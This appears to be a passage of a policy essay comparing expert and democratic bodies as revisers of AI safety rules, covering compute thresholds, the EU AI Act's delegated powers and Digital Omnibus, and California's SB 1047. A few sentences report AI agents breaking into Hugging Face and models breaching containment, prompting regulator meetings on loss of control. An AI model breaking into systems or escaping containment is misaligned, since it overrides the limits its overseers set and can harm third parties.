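# Expert Bodies and Democratic Bodies as Holders of the Power to Revise AI Safety Rules

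## Why AI safety rules need revising, and how to judge who revises them

AI safety rules are requirements meant to limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do, from faulty medical advice to large-scale accidents and attacks. They include statutes, treaty clauses, and policies that AI companies write for themselves. A typical rule specifies which AI models it covers and what their developers must do, such as test a model before release or report serious incidents. Both choices depend on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The technology changes from month to month, but a legal text changes only when somebody with the authority to revise it does so.

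*Revision power* is the authority to change a rule already in force, and its *holder* is the person or body whose decision changes the rule. A committee that only advises the holder does not hold this power, even if the holder nearly always follows its advice. Arguments about who should hold revision power mostly concern expert bodies and democratic bodies. An *expert body*, such as a scientific panel or a specialised regulator, is made up of people chosen for their knowledge. A *democratic body* gets its authority from the public, either through elections, as a legislature does, or through a lottery that makes its members representative of the population, as in a citizens' assembly.

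### What there is to revise

A revision can change a technical parameter, a duty or a basic aim. Technical parameters are the numbers and definitions inside a rule. The best-known one in AI law is the *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Duties are what a developer must or must not do, such as letting outsiders test a model. Basic aims concern how much risk the public should bear and for what benefit, such as whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a mass-casualty accident is acceptable.

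A legislature that lets a regulator change a numerical threshold may be giving it much of the power to decide whom the law covers. If the regulator raises the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the law's duties keep their wording but no longer apply to developers whose models fall between the two figures.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because, other things being equal, more compute has meant a more capable model. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train this year could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP next year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and 3.7 × 10²² after three. If a legislature set a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP because of what models of that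 size could do, then three years later the threshold would miss equally capable models trained with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

Legislators could try to write the decline into the law, with a threshold that starts at T and falls to T / rⁿ after n years, where r is the yearly gain in efficiency. But nobody knows r well. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models released up to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This makes r about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, a threshold of 10²⁴ would fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ at the slowest of these rates and about 7 × 10²¹ at the fastest. These results differ by a factor of 25, so somebody would still need to correct the formula.

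As training budgets grow, more models cross any fixed threshold. A threshold that once covered only a single company's largest model may, some years later, cover the everyday products of dozens of firms. A legislature that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one that wants to burden only the few developers at the frontier has to raise it as spending grows. Measurement can't settle which aim the threshold should serve, so even the most technical revision can reopen the question of what the rules are for.

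### Possible holders and four tests

Panels, regulators, legislatures and assemblies can hold revision power, as can a company over its own rulebook or governments jointly under a treaty. Some proposals combine holders in a *multi-key arrangement*, under which a change takes effect only if several independent bodies approve it. Four tests help compare these options.

Competence means knowing enough to change a rule in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Someone choosing between training-compute thresholds of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, needs to know what models trained with each amount can do, which an excellent lawyer may not know.

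Legitimacy is what makes people regard a decision as rightfully made even when they disagree with it. The founder of a small AI company who is ordered to pay for outside testing may accept the order from a parliament she can help vote out, but fight the same order from a panel she had no part in choosing. Elections don't guarantee legitimacy, though. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) cites surveys in which trust in the national government falls below 35% in many EU member states.

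The speed of revision matters because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. If a revision takes two years and algorithms improve threefold each year, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen to a ninth by the time the new threshold applies.

Resistance to capture is a body's ability to withstand steady influence from an interest it should be independent of. The usual worry is industry, because an official who hopes for a job at an AI company may treat it leniently. Politicians can also capture a body by appointing members who will give them the answers they want.

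Expertise doesn't guarantee speed, though it may seem natural to credit experts with competence and speed and elected bodies with legitimacy. Ter-Minassian reports the argument that AI moves faster than democratic deliberation and that high-stakes decisions often demand an immediate, expert-informed response. But the lawyer Scherer (2016) points out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* that to amend a rule, a US federal agency must prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from a White House office and call for extensive public comment. By the time the rule applies, the product may already have done its harm or become obsolete.

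### The case for delegation

Legislatures have long handled technical subjects by *delegation*, which means granting limited rule-making power to another body. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Majone (1998) calls these bodies non-majoritarian institutions, which fulfil public functions but do not answer directly to voters or elected representatives. Central banks and competition authorities are examples.

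Majone thinks politicians' lack of expertise explains less about why they delegate than people suppose, since legislators write extremely detailed tax law and can hire experts when they need them. Delegation also saves time, because legislators find it harder to agree on a bill the more exactly it spells out its costs and benefits. And it lets politicians pass on the blame for failures, though it leaves them less certain about what the regulator will do.

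Majone's main reason for giving power to regulators outside daily politics is that they make promises about long-term policy credible. A democratic government holds power only for a time and can't bind its successor, so any such promise it makes can be reversed. For example, once a utility company has spent its money on pipes and cables, which it can't move elsewhere, politicians may be tempted to force prices below cost to please voters. The company foresees this and invests too little to begin with. Majone cites economic historians who argue that nearly thirty US states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 because the commissions stopped cities from imposing onerous rules that would scare off investment.

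Something similar could hold for AI. A government may promise strict safety rules and then loosen them before an election, or when a large domestic developer threatens to leave. But Majone's strongest argument is for keeping policy steady, and a compute threshold has to change. A regulator can do both only if it is committed to a stable aim and free to change the threshold that serves it, which requires someone to have stated the aim clearly. The premise that independent bodies are far-sighted is also disputed. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on the European Union's independent institutions, argues that their claim to pursue long-term goals looks increasingly outdated in a period of volatility and emergency government.

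Majone acknowledges that delegation reduces democratic control. Regulators may not share the objectives of those who appoint them, and this has drawbacks. He would keep regulators independent and strengthen the arrangements that hold them accountable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is mainly about whether a superintelligent machine could ever hold public authority. In it, Rost argues that delegation works because the legislature or electorate can monitor the delegate, assess its performance and take the power back. If legislators can't tell whether a revised safety threshold is sensible, their right to reverse it is worth much less.

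### Which tasks suit officials

In 2007 the economists Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, built a formal model of the choice. Their premise is that top officials and politicians work for different rewards. Officials want to look able in the eyes of their peers and future employers, whereas politicians want to clear the bar for re-election and gain nothing by clearing it with room to spare. The result of a policy is

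y = θ + a + ε

where θ is the policymaker's ability, a is effort and ε is noise. Outsiders observe only y. Write V for the variance of ability (how unsure everyone is about how able the policymaker will prove) and N for the variance of the noise. Each policymaker puts in effort until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it, and the rewards are:

- for the official, V / (V + N), the share of a good result that observers credit to ability;
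- for the politician, 1 / √(2π(V + N)), the gain in the chance of re-election.

With V = N = 1 these come to 0.50 and 0.28. The size of the gap means little, because it depends on the values that Alesina and Tabellini give to reputation and to office (they set both to 1), but the direction of change matters. If V rises to 4, as for a difficult task at which some people are far better than others, the official's incentive rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18. The official now has more to prove, whereas politicians' results depend so much on how talented they happen to be that extra effort hardly changes their chance of keeping office. Making the result depend more on ability than on effort shifts the balance the same way.

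Measurable results are a reason to give a task to officials only if their professional peers can read results that voters can't, which Alesina and Tabellini think is likely for technically demanding work. They conclude that poor monitoring by itself is no argument for either side, because noise weakens both incentives. With V back at 1 and the noise N raised to 4, the incentives fall to 0.20 and 0.18.

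Their analysis also supports giving officials some of the tasks that distribute gains and losses, which are usually all left to politicians. Suppose three voters share a cake. A politician who needs two votes gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third, and can make less effort because the third voter's share helps win the other two's support. An official told to divide the cake equally does better for the voters as a group. But if nobody can write the instruction precisely enough, and the official divides the cake arbitrarily, cautious voters are safer with the politician, who always has to satisfy two of the three. The choice therefore depends on whether someone can define "fair" in advance. Politicians will want to keep such tasks whatever voters prefer, because handing out benefits helps them stay in office. The fact that legislatures rarely delegate distributive decisions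 is therefore weak evidence that legislatures should make them.

A sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2008), extended the model to several tasks. In the extended model, politicians do better when society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when it is important to compensate those who lose. Officials do better when short-term thinking is a danger or when vested interests have large stakes. AI safety rules seem to meet nearly all of these conditions. The companies have enormous stakes and elections come every few years, which favors officials. But the public has hardly settled what it wants from AI, and the benefits and burdens fall unevenly, which favors politicians.

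### Risk thresholds mix facts and values

The classic case for delegating to experts is hard to apply to AI mainly because setting a safety rule requires both a prediction and a judgment about who should bear the costs and risks. For example, a regulator might have to decide whether models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP need outside testing before release. Experiments can indicate what a criminal could do with those models, but not whether a given reduction in danger is worth the cost. Developers and their customers bear that cost, while the danger falls on people who may never use the product.

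Scherer argues that setting the level of acceptable public risk inherently involves weighing values, so bodies with strong democratic legitimacy should set it. He quotes the legal scholar James Freedman, who holds that taking an issue "out of politics" changes only the forum that decides it, not the nature of the issue. Rost cites a related point from the philosopher David Estlund, that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Estlund calls the mistake of assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy.

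A defender of expert rule can answer that voters are poorly placed to judge the facts. Ter-Minassian draws this position from the work of Étienne Klein, who stresses that scientific truth is established by rigorous testing, not by vote. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, in which epidemiological expertise took precedence over public opinion on lockdowns. I think the example supports both sides, and probably counts more against Klein, because an epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a lockdown prevents, but epidemiology can't determine how many months of closed schools that is worth.

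A natural compromise is for the legislature to set the tolerable risk and for experts to work out the threshold that achieves it. Alesina and Tabellini describe a similar arrangement in Britain, where politicians choose an inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. But inflation is measured and published every month, and there is no comparable measure of the chance that a model of a given size will contribute to a catastrophe. An official told to "keep the risk low" can therefore choose from a wide range of thresholds, and still makes much of the value judgement.

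### Scherer's agency

Scherer's article is an early attempt to work through these choices for AI. It compares the three kinds of public institution that could regulate AI in the United States.

Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public but the least technical knowledge. Only members of the relevant committee hear the expert witnesses, and they have little time. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on calls to donors and other contacts. Legislatures can, however, delegate to an agency and control it by cutting its budget, summoning its heads to hearings or withdrawing its powers.

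Agencies can employ specialists who spend all year on one problem, and their founders can shield them from electoral pressure. Scherer is careful about how far this goes for AI. When a technology is new, the people who understand it are mostly the ones building it, and private companies pay a premium for them. Expertise also dates. A specialist in this generation of systems may be a poor judge of the next. And the freedom to design an agency from scratch largely ends once the founding statute has passed, because legislators fear that it will widen its own mission. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, are more pessimistic, and hold that regulators, like legislatures, lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. They would have governments oblige companies to buy oversight from private regulators. (Clark's affiliation on the paper is Anthropic,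 an AI developer that such rules would bind, which matters for the test of capture.)

Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case, but they can act only after someone has suffered harm and brought a claim. They hear experts the litigants picked, and their standards may take years to settle. Scherer proposes that courts allocate responsibility for harm, the legislature set the goals, and an agency write the detailed rules.

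His proposed statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Developers of certified systems would face limited liability, so a victim would have to prove negligence. Uncertified systems would remain legal, but everyone in the chain from designer to seller would be strictly liable for the harm they cause. A board of governors, appointed by the executive and approved by the legislature, would make the rules.

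The draft contains separate routes for revision, according to what is up for change:

- The board must review its definition of AI periodically and amend it as the industry changes, but the legislature has to ratify the result, because the definition settles how far the agency's own power reaches.
- Amendments to the rules for testing uncertified systems can take a fast track. They apply at once, and public comment and a ratifying vote follow. (One of the limits that Scherer imagines for these tests is a ceiling on computational power, a forerunner of today's thresholds.)
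- Other rules take the ordinary route of publication months ahead, public comment and a vote of the board.

Requiring the legislature to ratify definitions addresses the worry that whoever controls a parameter controls the law's reach, and the fast track addresses the worry about speed. The third route, which covers certification standards such as how much risk of physical harm a system may pose, is harder to square with Scherer's own principles. These standards come close to deciding what level of risk is acceptable, which Scherer considers a choice for the legislature. Yet the legislature contributes only a statement that AI should be safe, secure, susceptible to human control and aligned with human interests, and nobody could derive a risk level from that statement.

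A commentary on the article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also questions whether agencies are competent to judge safety. If AI systems act in ways their designers did not foresee, an agency's staff may be unable to certify one as safe. Scherer partly concedes this when he writes that further research, and even public operation, may be the only way to find out which types of AI are harmful. In that case, some of the evidence for revising a standard will arrive only after systems approved under it are in use.

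## The European Union's AI Act: a regulator that may change one number and a legislature that changed the law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms use to build products. Three institutions take part in changing the Act. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. National governments nominate its members and the European Parliament approves them. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and adopt the Commission's proposals.

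The European Commission (2025) states in a list of frequently asked questions that the Act can be amended only through the legislative procedure, with some exceptions. The Commission may by itself change the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Demands to change the threshold became public in the summer of 2025, at about the same time as demands to postpone the duties for high-risk uses, a delay that only the legislature could grant. The two requests overlapped for more than a year, which provides a rare chance to compare a delegated power with an ordinary law.

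### How the Commission can change the threshold

Article 51 of the Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a model in this class must deal with risks of large-scale harm, which, according to The Brussels Times, include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence.

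The third paragraph of the article empowers the Commission to amend the threshold through a *delegated act*, a decision by which the executive alters part of a law without a new law. The steps are in Article 97, much of which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restated when it amended the Act in July 2026:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts whom each member state names. The Scientific Panel, a group of outside researchers described below, may advise as well.
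2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
3. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object. One objection is enough to stop it.

An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, including those who are absent, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither body objects, the change takes effect. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold, releasing a group of providers from the extra duties, without any elected politician voting on it.

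The Parliament and the Council also have longer-term control over the power itself. They conferred it for five years from 1 August 2024, so the first term ends in the summer of 2029. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before then. The power renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Under an ordinary sunset clause, by contrast, a rule lapses unless the legislature renews it.

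Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, with effect from the day after the decision is published, but earlier delegated acts stay in force. If the Parliament came to regret a higher threshold after the objection period, it could stop the Commission from changing the threshold again, but restoring the old one would take a new law, which the Commission would have to propose.

On paper, Article 97 meets Rost's condition that a legislature can monitor its delegate and take the power back. Its tools can only restrain the Commission, though, not make it act. Under Article 51 the Commission "shall" amend the threshold, but only "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission is the first judge of what is necessary. Although the EU treaties allow a lawsuit for failure to act, a claimant would struggle to win one because the law sets no deadline.

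The European Commission has given some guidance on which way the threshold should move. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, it says it may update the figure so that the threshold still singles out the most advanced models. As training budgets grow, this aim calls for a higher threshold. The Commission adds that society may adapt to increasingly capable models, which could also change which ones count as a systemic risk.

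A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger would instead have to fall as algorithms improve. But the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to the frontier, which gives the Commission some guidance on which aim to follow. The Commission still decides how many models count as "the most advanced".

The Commission can also keep the figure and correct misclassifications one model at a time. Guidelines of July 2025, summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), allow a provider to contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. The Commission can designate even a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These decisions are easier to defend than a new threshold because each concerns one product and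 its evidence, but they take more work per model.

### The Scientific Panel

The Act's expert body in the strict sense is the Scientific Panel, which Article 68 created to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission chooses its members for their expertise, and they must be independent of any AI provider. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) noted that applications would close on 14 September 2025. On 2 June 2026, ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* reported that the Commission had appointed 60 people. Choosing them had taken more than eight months, and the duties on general-purpose models had applied for their first ten months without a panel.

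According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and the Commission preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. Most members work at universities, and the rest at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Thirteen of the 60 are listed under countries outside the Union, including the United States, Canada and China. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

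The panel's competence would be hard to improve much, and publishing members' interests helps guard against capture by industry. The panel has closer ties to the Commission, which selects the members and decides whether to renew them after two years. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sets much of the agenda. The list of members also includes an Alessandro Abate, which is the name of the Oxford professor whom the AI Office has appointed as its Lead Scientific Adviser. None of this shows that the panel's advice is deferential to the Commission, but members who want a second term depend on the Commission to grant it.

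The panel's one formal power is the *qualified alert*, under Article 90. It can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level, or that a model not yet in the systemic-risk class belongs there. The alert must give reasons and identify the provider. The Commission may then investigate the model or designate it as a systemic-risk model, but it does not have to do either.

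An alert concerns a particular model, so it can't move the threshold. The panel may advise on how to classify models, which could include advising that 10²⁵ is the wrong figure. But like the UN's scientific panel on AI, it has no power to revise the rules. It can't block changes either. Even if all 60 members opposed a higher threshold, the Commission could still adopt it as long as neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports an outside recommendation to strengthen institutions such as the panel and to combine British-style technical expertise with the EU's regulatory powers.

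### The threshold dispute, 2025–2026

In June 2025, Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, asked for "a regular cadence" for revising the systemic-risk thresholds and, over the long term, an approach based on capabilities (Bitkom, 2025).

The next month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex, that the Commission would brief governments at a meeting on 18 September about its plan to update the threshold. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian machine-learning researcher, also wanted a revised threshold and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital rules.

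These two groups wanted revision for different reasons. A government that wants to spare a domestic company has an interest in a high threshold whatever the risk, which is the sort of pressure the test of capture is about. A researcher who says the figure is out of date may want a higher number, a lower one or a different measure. Agreement that a rule needs revising can therefore look broader than it is, and it tends to shrink when someone has to choose the new figure.

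In principle, the Commission could have acted quickly. If it had adopted a delegated act on the day of the September briefing, the new threshold could have been in force on 18 December 2025, or on 18 March 2026 if the Parliament or the Council had asked for the extra three months.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the secondary rules under the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, which would help to judge individual models. A summary of the same document, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. According to the summary, such a list matters because the Commission decides when to adopt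 a secondary measure if the law sets no date for it.

By April there was still no commitment. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. The Commission had said in its questions and answers that a handful of companies made systemic-risk models.

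On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. The breadth of the threshold now had a practical drawback, because the AI Office has few staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is a reason to narrow the class of models that is unrelated to protecting European firms, although the office could also achieve that focus by choosing its cases and leaving the threshold unchanged.

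The panel began work in the same summer. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which gave the panel an incident to consider. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents of loss of control, how far people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Within days, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

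The panel's next regular meeting was on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. In the afternoon, the members set the scope of their first work, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

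That account mentions no qualified alert and no plan for the threshold. Members could propose further topics, so they may still prompt a review. According to the public record, however, the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of November 2026, sixteen months after the first reports of a plan to update it. The panel had been useful sooner in enforcing the existing rules, where it could suggest questions for the office to send.

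### The AI Omnibus

The legislature revised the Act after companies and governments asked for delays. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies published a letter requesting a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not willing to offer a general grace period at that stage. By November the German government was also asking to delay the high-risk duties, and France joined it. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* quotes the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, supporting a 12-month freeze to give companies time to adapt.

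In the same month the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI (an "omnibus" is a law that amends many provisions at once). Most of the Act's rules, including nearly all those for high-risk systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or a year later. The official reason for changing these dates, given in the Omnibus's recitals, was that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late and member states had been slow to set up their own authorities.

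The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once it found that the standards and other support were ready, with fixed latest dates as a backstop. This would have given it control of a second number, the start date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported in January that some were questioning the Commission's discretion to shift deadlines, and that the prospect of delay was already slowing companies' investment in compliance.

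The governments gradually took that discretion away. At one stage, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*, they unanimously wanted the Commission to be able to bring some duties forward, but they also wanted to control the pace themselves. Denmark welcomed definite deadlines in comments due by 26 February (Council of the EU, 2026). The final law contains only fixed dates, the latest that the Commission had proposed as a backstop. Companies therefore got the longest delay on offer, and the Commission lost the option of ending it early.

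| Duties for | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*, the delay is meant to ensure that businesses have the standards before the duties begin. But The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates don't depend on the publication of standards, and that companies should not plan on another extension. If the standards are late again, the legislature will face the same choice in 2027 that it faced in 2025.

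Several other changes lightened the rules. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk.

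Yet the legislators did not give companies everything they had asked for. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a high-risk area, must register it in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but most member states wanted to keep it in a simpler form, and it survived. Agence Europe named France as the only member state explicitly in favour of abolition. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more enforcement responsibilities, including for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and allowed it to inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

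The legislators tightened the Act most in Article 5, the list of banned practices, where they added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026, these prohibit AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Spain had proposed a new prohibition in the Council's February comments, and Belgium supported it. The recitals cite technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the spread of "nudification" apps. Only the legislature could add the bans, because the Commission's delegated powers don't extend to Article 5.

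Their wording shows how a rule can become outdated less easily than a compute threshold. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce the abusive material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it. The recitals explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. As protective techniques improve, the duty rises without anyone amending the law. However, companies have no number to check themselves against, and officials and courts decide case by case what was adequate.

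The remaining steps went quickly. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament settled its own on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University (2026). The institutions reached agreement on 7 May. The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July, published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems.

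The votes give this revision a claim to legitimacy that a delegated act lacks, although perhaps a weaker one than the size of the majority suggests. According to a note on the June sitting by the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament adopted only one compromise amendment, and its position reflected what the institutions had already agreed. Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission had done the bargaining in closed meetings, and the full chamber accepted the result as a package. Still, every member had to vote on it in public, and anyone can look up how they voted.

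### Were the delegates faster?

The revisions of 2025 and 2026 do not fit the common argument for delegation, which is that specialists can adjust a rule in weeks while a legislature takes years. The original Act does fit it, since it took more than three years from proposal to adoption. But in the revisions, the legislature changed dozens of provisions about eight months after the Commission's proposal, and a little under thirteen months after the chief executives' letter. The Commission had one figure to change and at most six months to wait once it had decided, but after sixteen months it had not changed the figure.

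The Act gave the power to revise the threshold to the Commission, not to the scientists, who were not appointed until June 2026. The Commission employs specialists but answers to political leaders, so the case mostly tests delegation to an executive, not to experts. It weakens the claim that delegating a number ensures that somebody will keep it current, but it does not show whether a scientific panel with its own vote would have been quicker.

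Both routes also begin with the Commission. The Parliament and the Council can't amend the Act until the Commission proposes it, so the Commission chose to put the Act before them and leave the threshold alone. However, the legislators then added bans of their own and could presumably have reconsidered the threshold too. They left Article 51 as it was and restated the Commission's power over it in Article 97, which is some evidence that they were content to let the Commission decide.

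A defender of the Commission would first argue that the Omnibus was more urgent. It had to take effect before 2 August 2026, when duties that nobody was ready for would begin. A stale threshold does damage gradually, as more models cross it each month, so no single day forces a decision. This explains a good deal, but it is less convincing for the summer of 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of models above the threshold. Tens of models were expected to be above it, and their providers had reason to want the figure settled before the Commission could fine them.

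A lack of political cover is probably the better explanation for the Commission's failure to raise the threshold, although there is no direct evidence of its motives. Raising it in 2025 or 2026 would have meant giving France and Germany what they wanted for their own firms, on the Commission's sole responsibility and without an independent panel to vouch for the new figure. After the July break-in, it would also have looked like loosening the rules during an emergency. The largest models would have stayed above any threshold under discussion, but that would have been hard to convey in news coverage. In the Omnibus, by contrast, 27 governments and a large majority of the Parliament shared the blame for a delay. Majone observed that politicians delegate partly to pass on blame, and this may lead the body that receives a power not to use it.

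The panel of 60 independent scientists could change this. If it published an opinion, the Commission would have a reason to act that didn't come from the French or German government, and would find it harder to do nothing. If the Commission still had not acted a year or two later, it could no longer cite a lack of political cover as an excuse.

Companies seem most likely to reply that they need legal certainty. Developers plan training runs well ahead, and a company that has hired a compliance team for a systemic-risk model would be unhappy if the model left the class six months later. A threshold that moves every time researchers publish a new efficiency estimate might be worse than one that is slightly wrong. In April 2026, Bertuzzi treated this tension between adaptability and predictability as the main issue.

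But the legislature was not much better at keeping its promises. It had given companies a date, then for the eight months before that date left them unsure whether it would hold. According to Bertuzzi, the uncertainty slowed their investment and unsettled people who had built careers on AI compliance. In a sense, the delay penalised the firms that had prepared on time, although some experts told him that early movers would keep an advantage. This supports Majone's view that elected bodies find it hard to commit to a policy, but it is little help to the case for the Commission, which proposed the delay.

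Bitkom's request for regular revision suggests that a threshold can be kept current without losing all its stability, because a company can plan around a review every January much as it plans around a tax year. The Act already requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year. A similar review of the threshold would not guarantee a good figure, or any change at all, but the Commission would have to explain in public any decision to leave it unchanged. Article 51 sets no date for such a review, and the Commission's delegated powers do not allow it to add one, so the legislature would have to.

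## California's frontier AI laws: from an expert board to annual advice to the legislature

The EU's compute threshold has no review deadline. California's lawmakers have twice written a review deadline for their own threshold into a bill, each time giving the power to change the threshold to a different body. Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have let a state agency change the threshold every year with the approval of a nine-member board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, leaves changes to the legislature, with annual advice from a state department. In September 2026 he signed SB 813 and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, which concern private organisations that check AI systems for risk and largely choose their own tests.

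### SB 1047: an agency to propose and a board to approve

SB 1047 would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A covered model that was trained further, or fine-tuned, would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost at least $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

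The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) fixed the compute figures only until 1 January 2027. It required the Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, to issue regulations updating them by that date and every year afterwards. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.

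The bill would also have required the agency's definition to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, so the agency would have had to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. The European Commission has no instruction this clear, because the AI Act ties its threshold to the most advanced models of the day. A court could have enforced the yearly deadline if the agency did nothing, although the old figures would have stayed in force in the meantime.

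No regulation could take effect until the Board of Frontier Models had approved it. The bill divided the nine seats among three appointing authorities:

| Appointed by | Members |
|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One member each from the open-source community and the AI industry; one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
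| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
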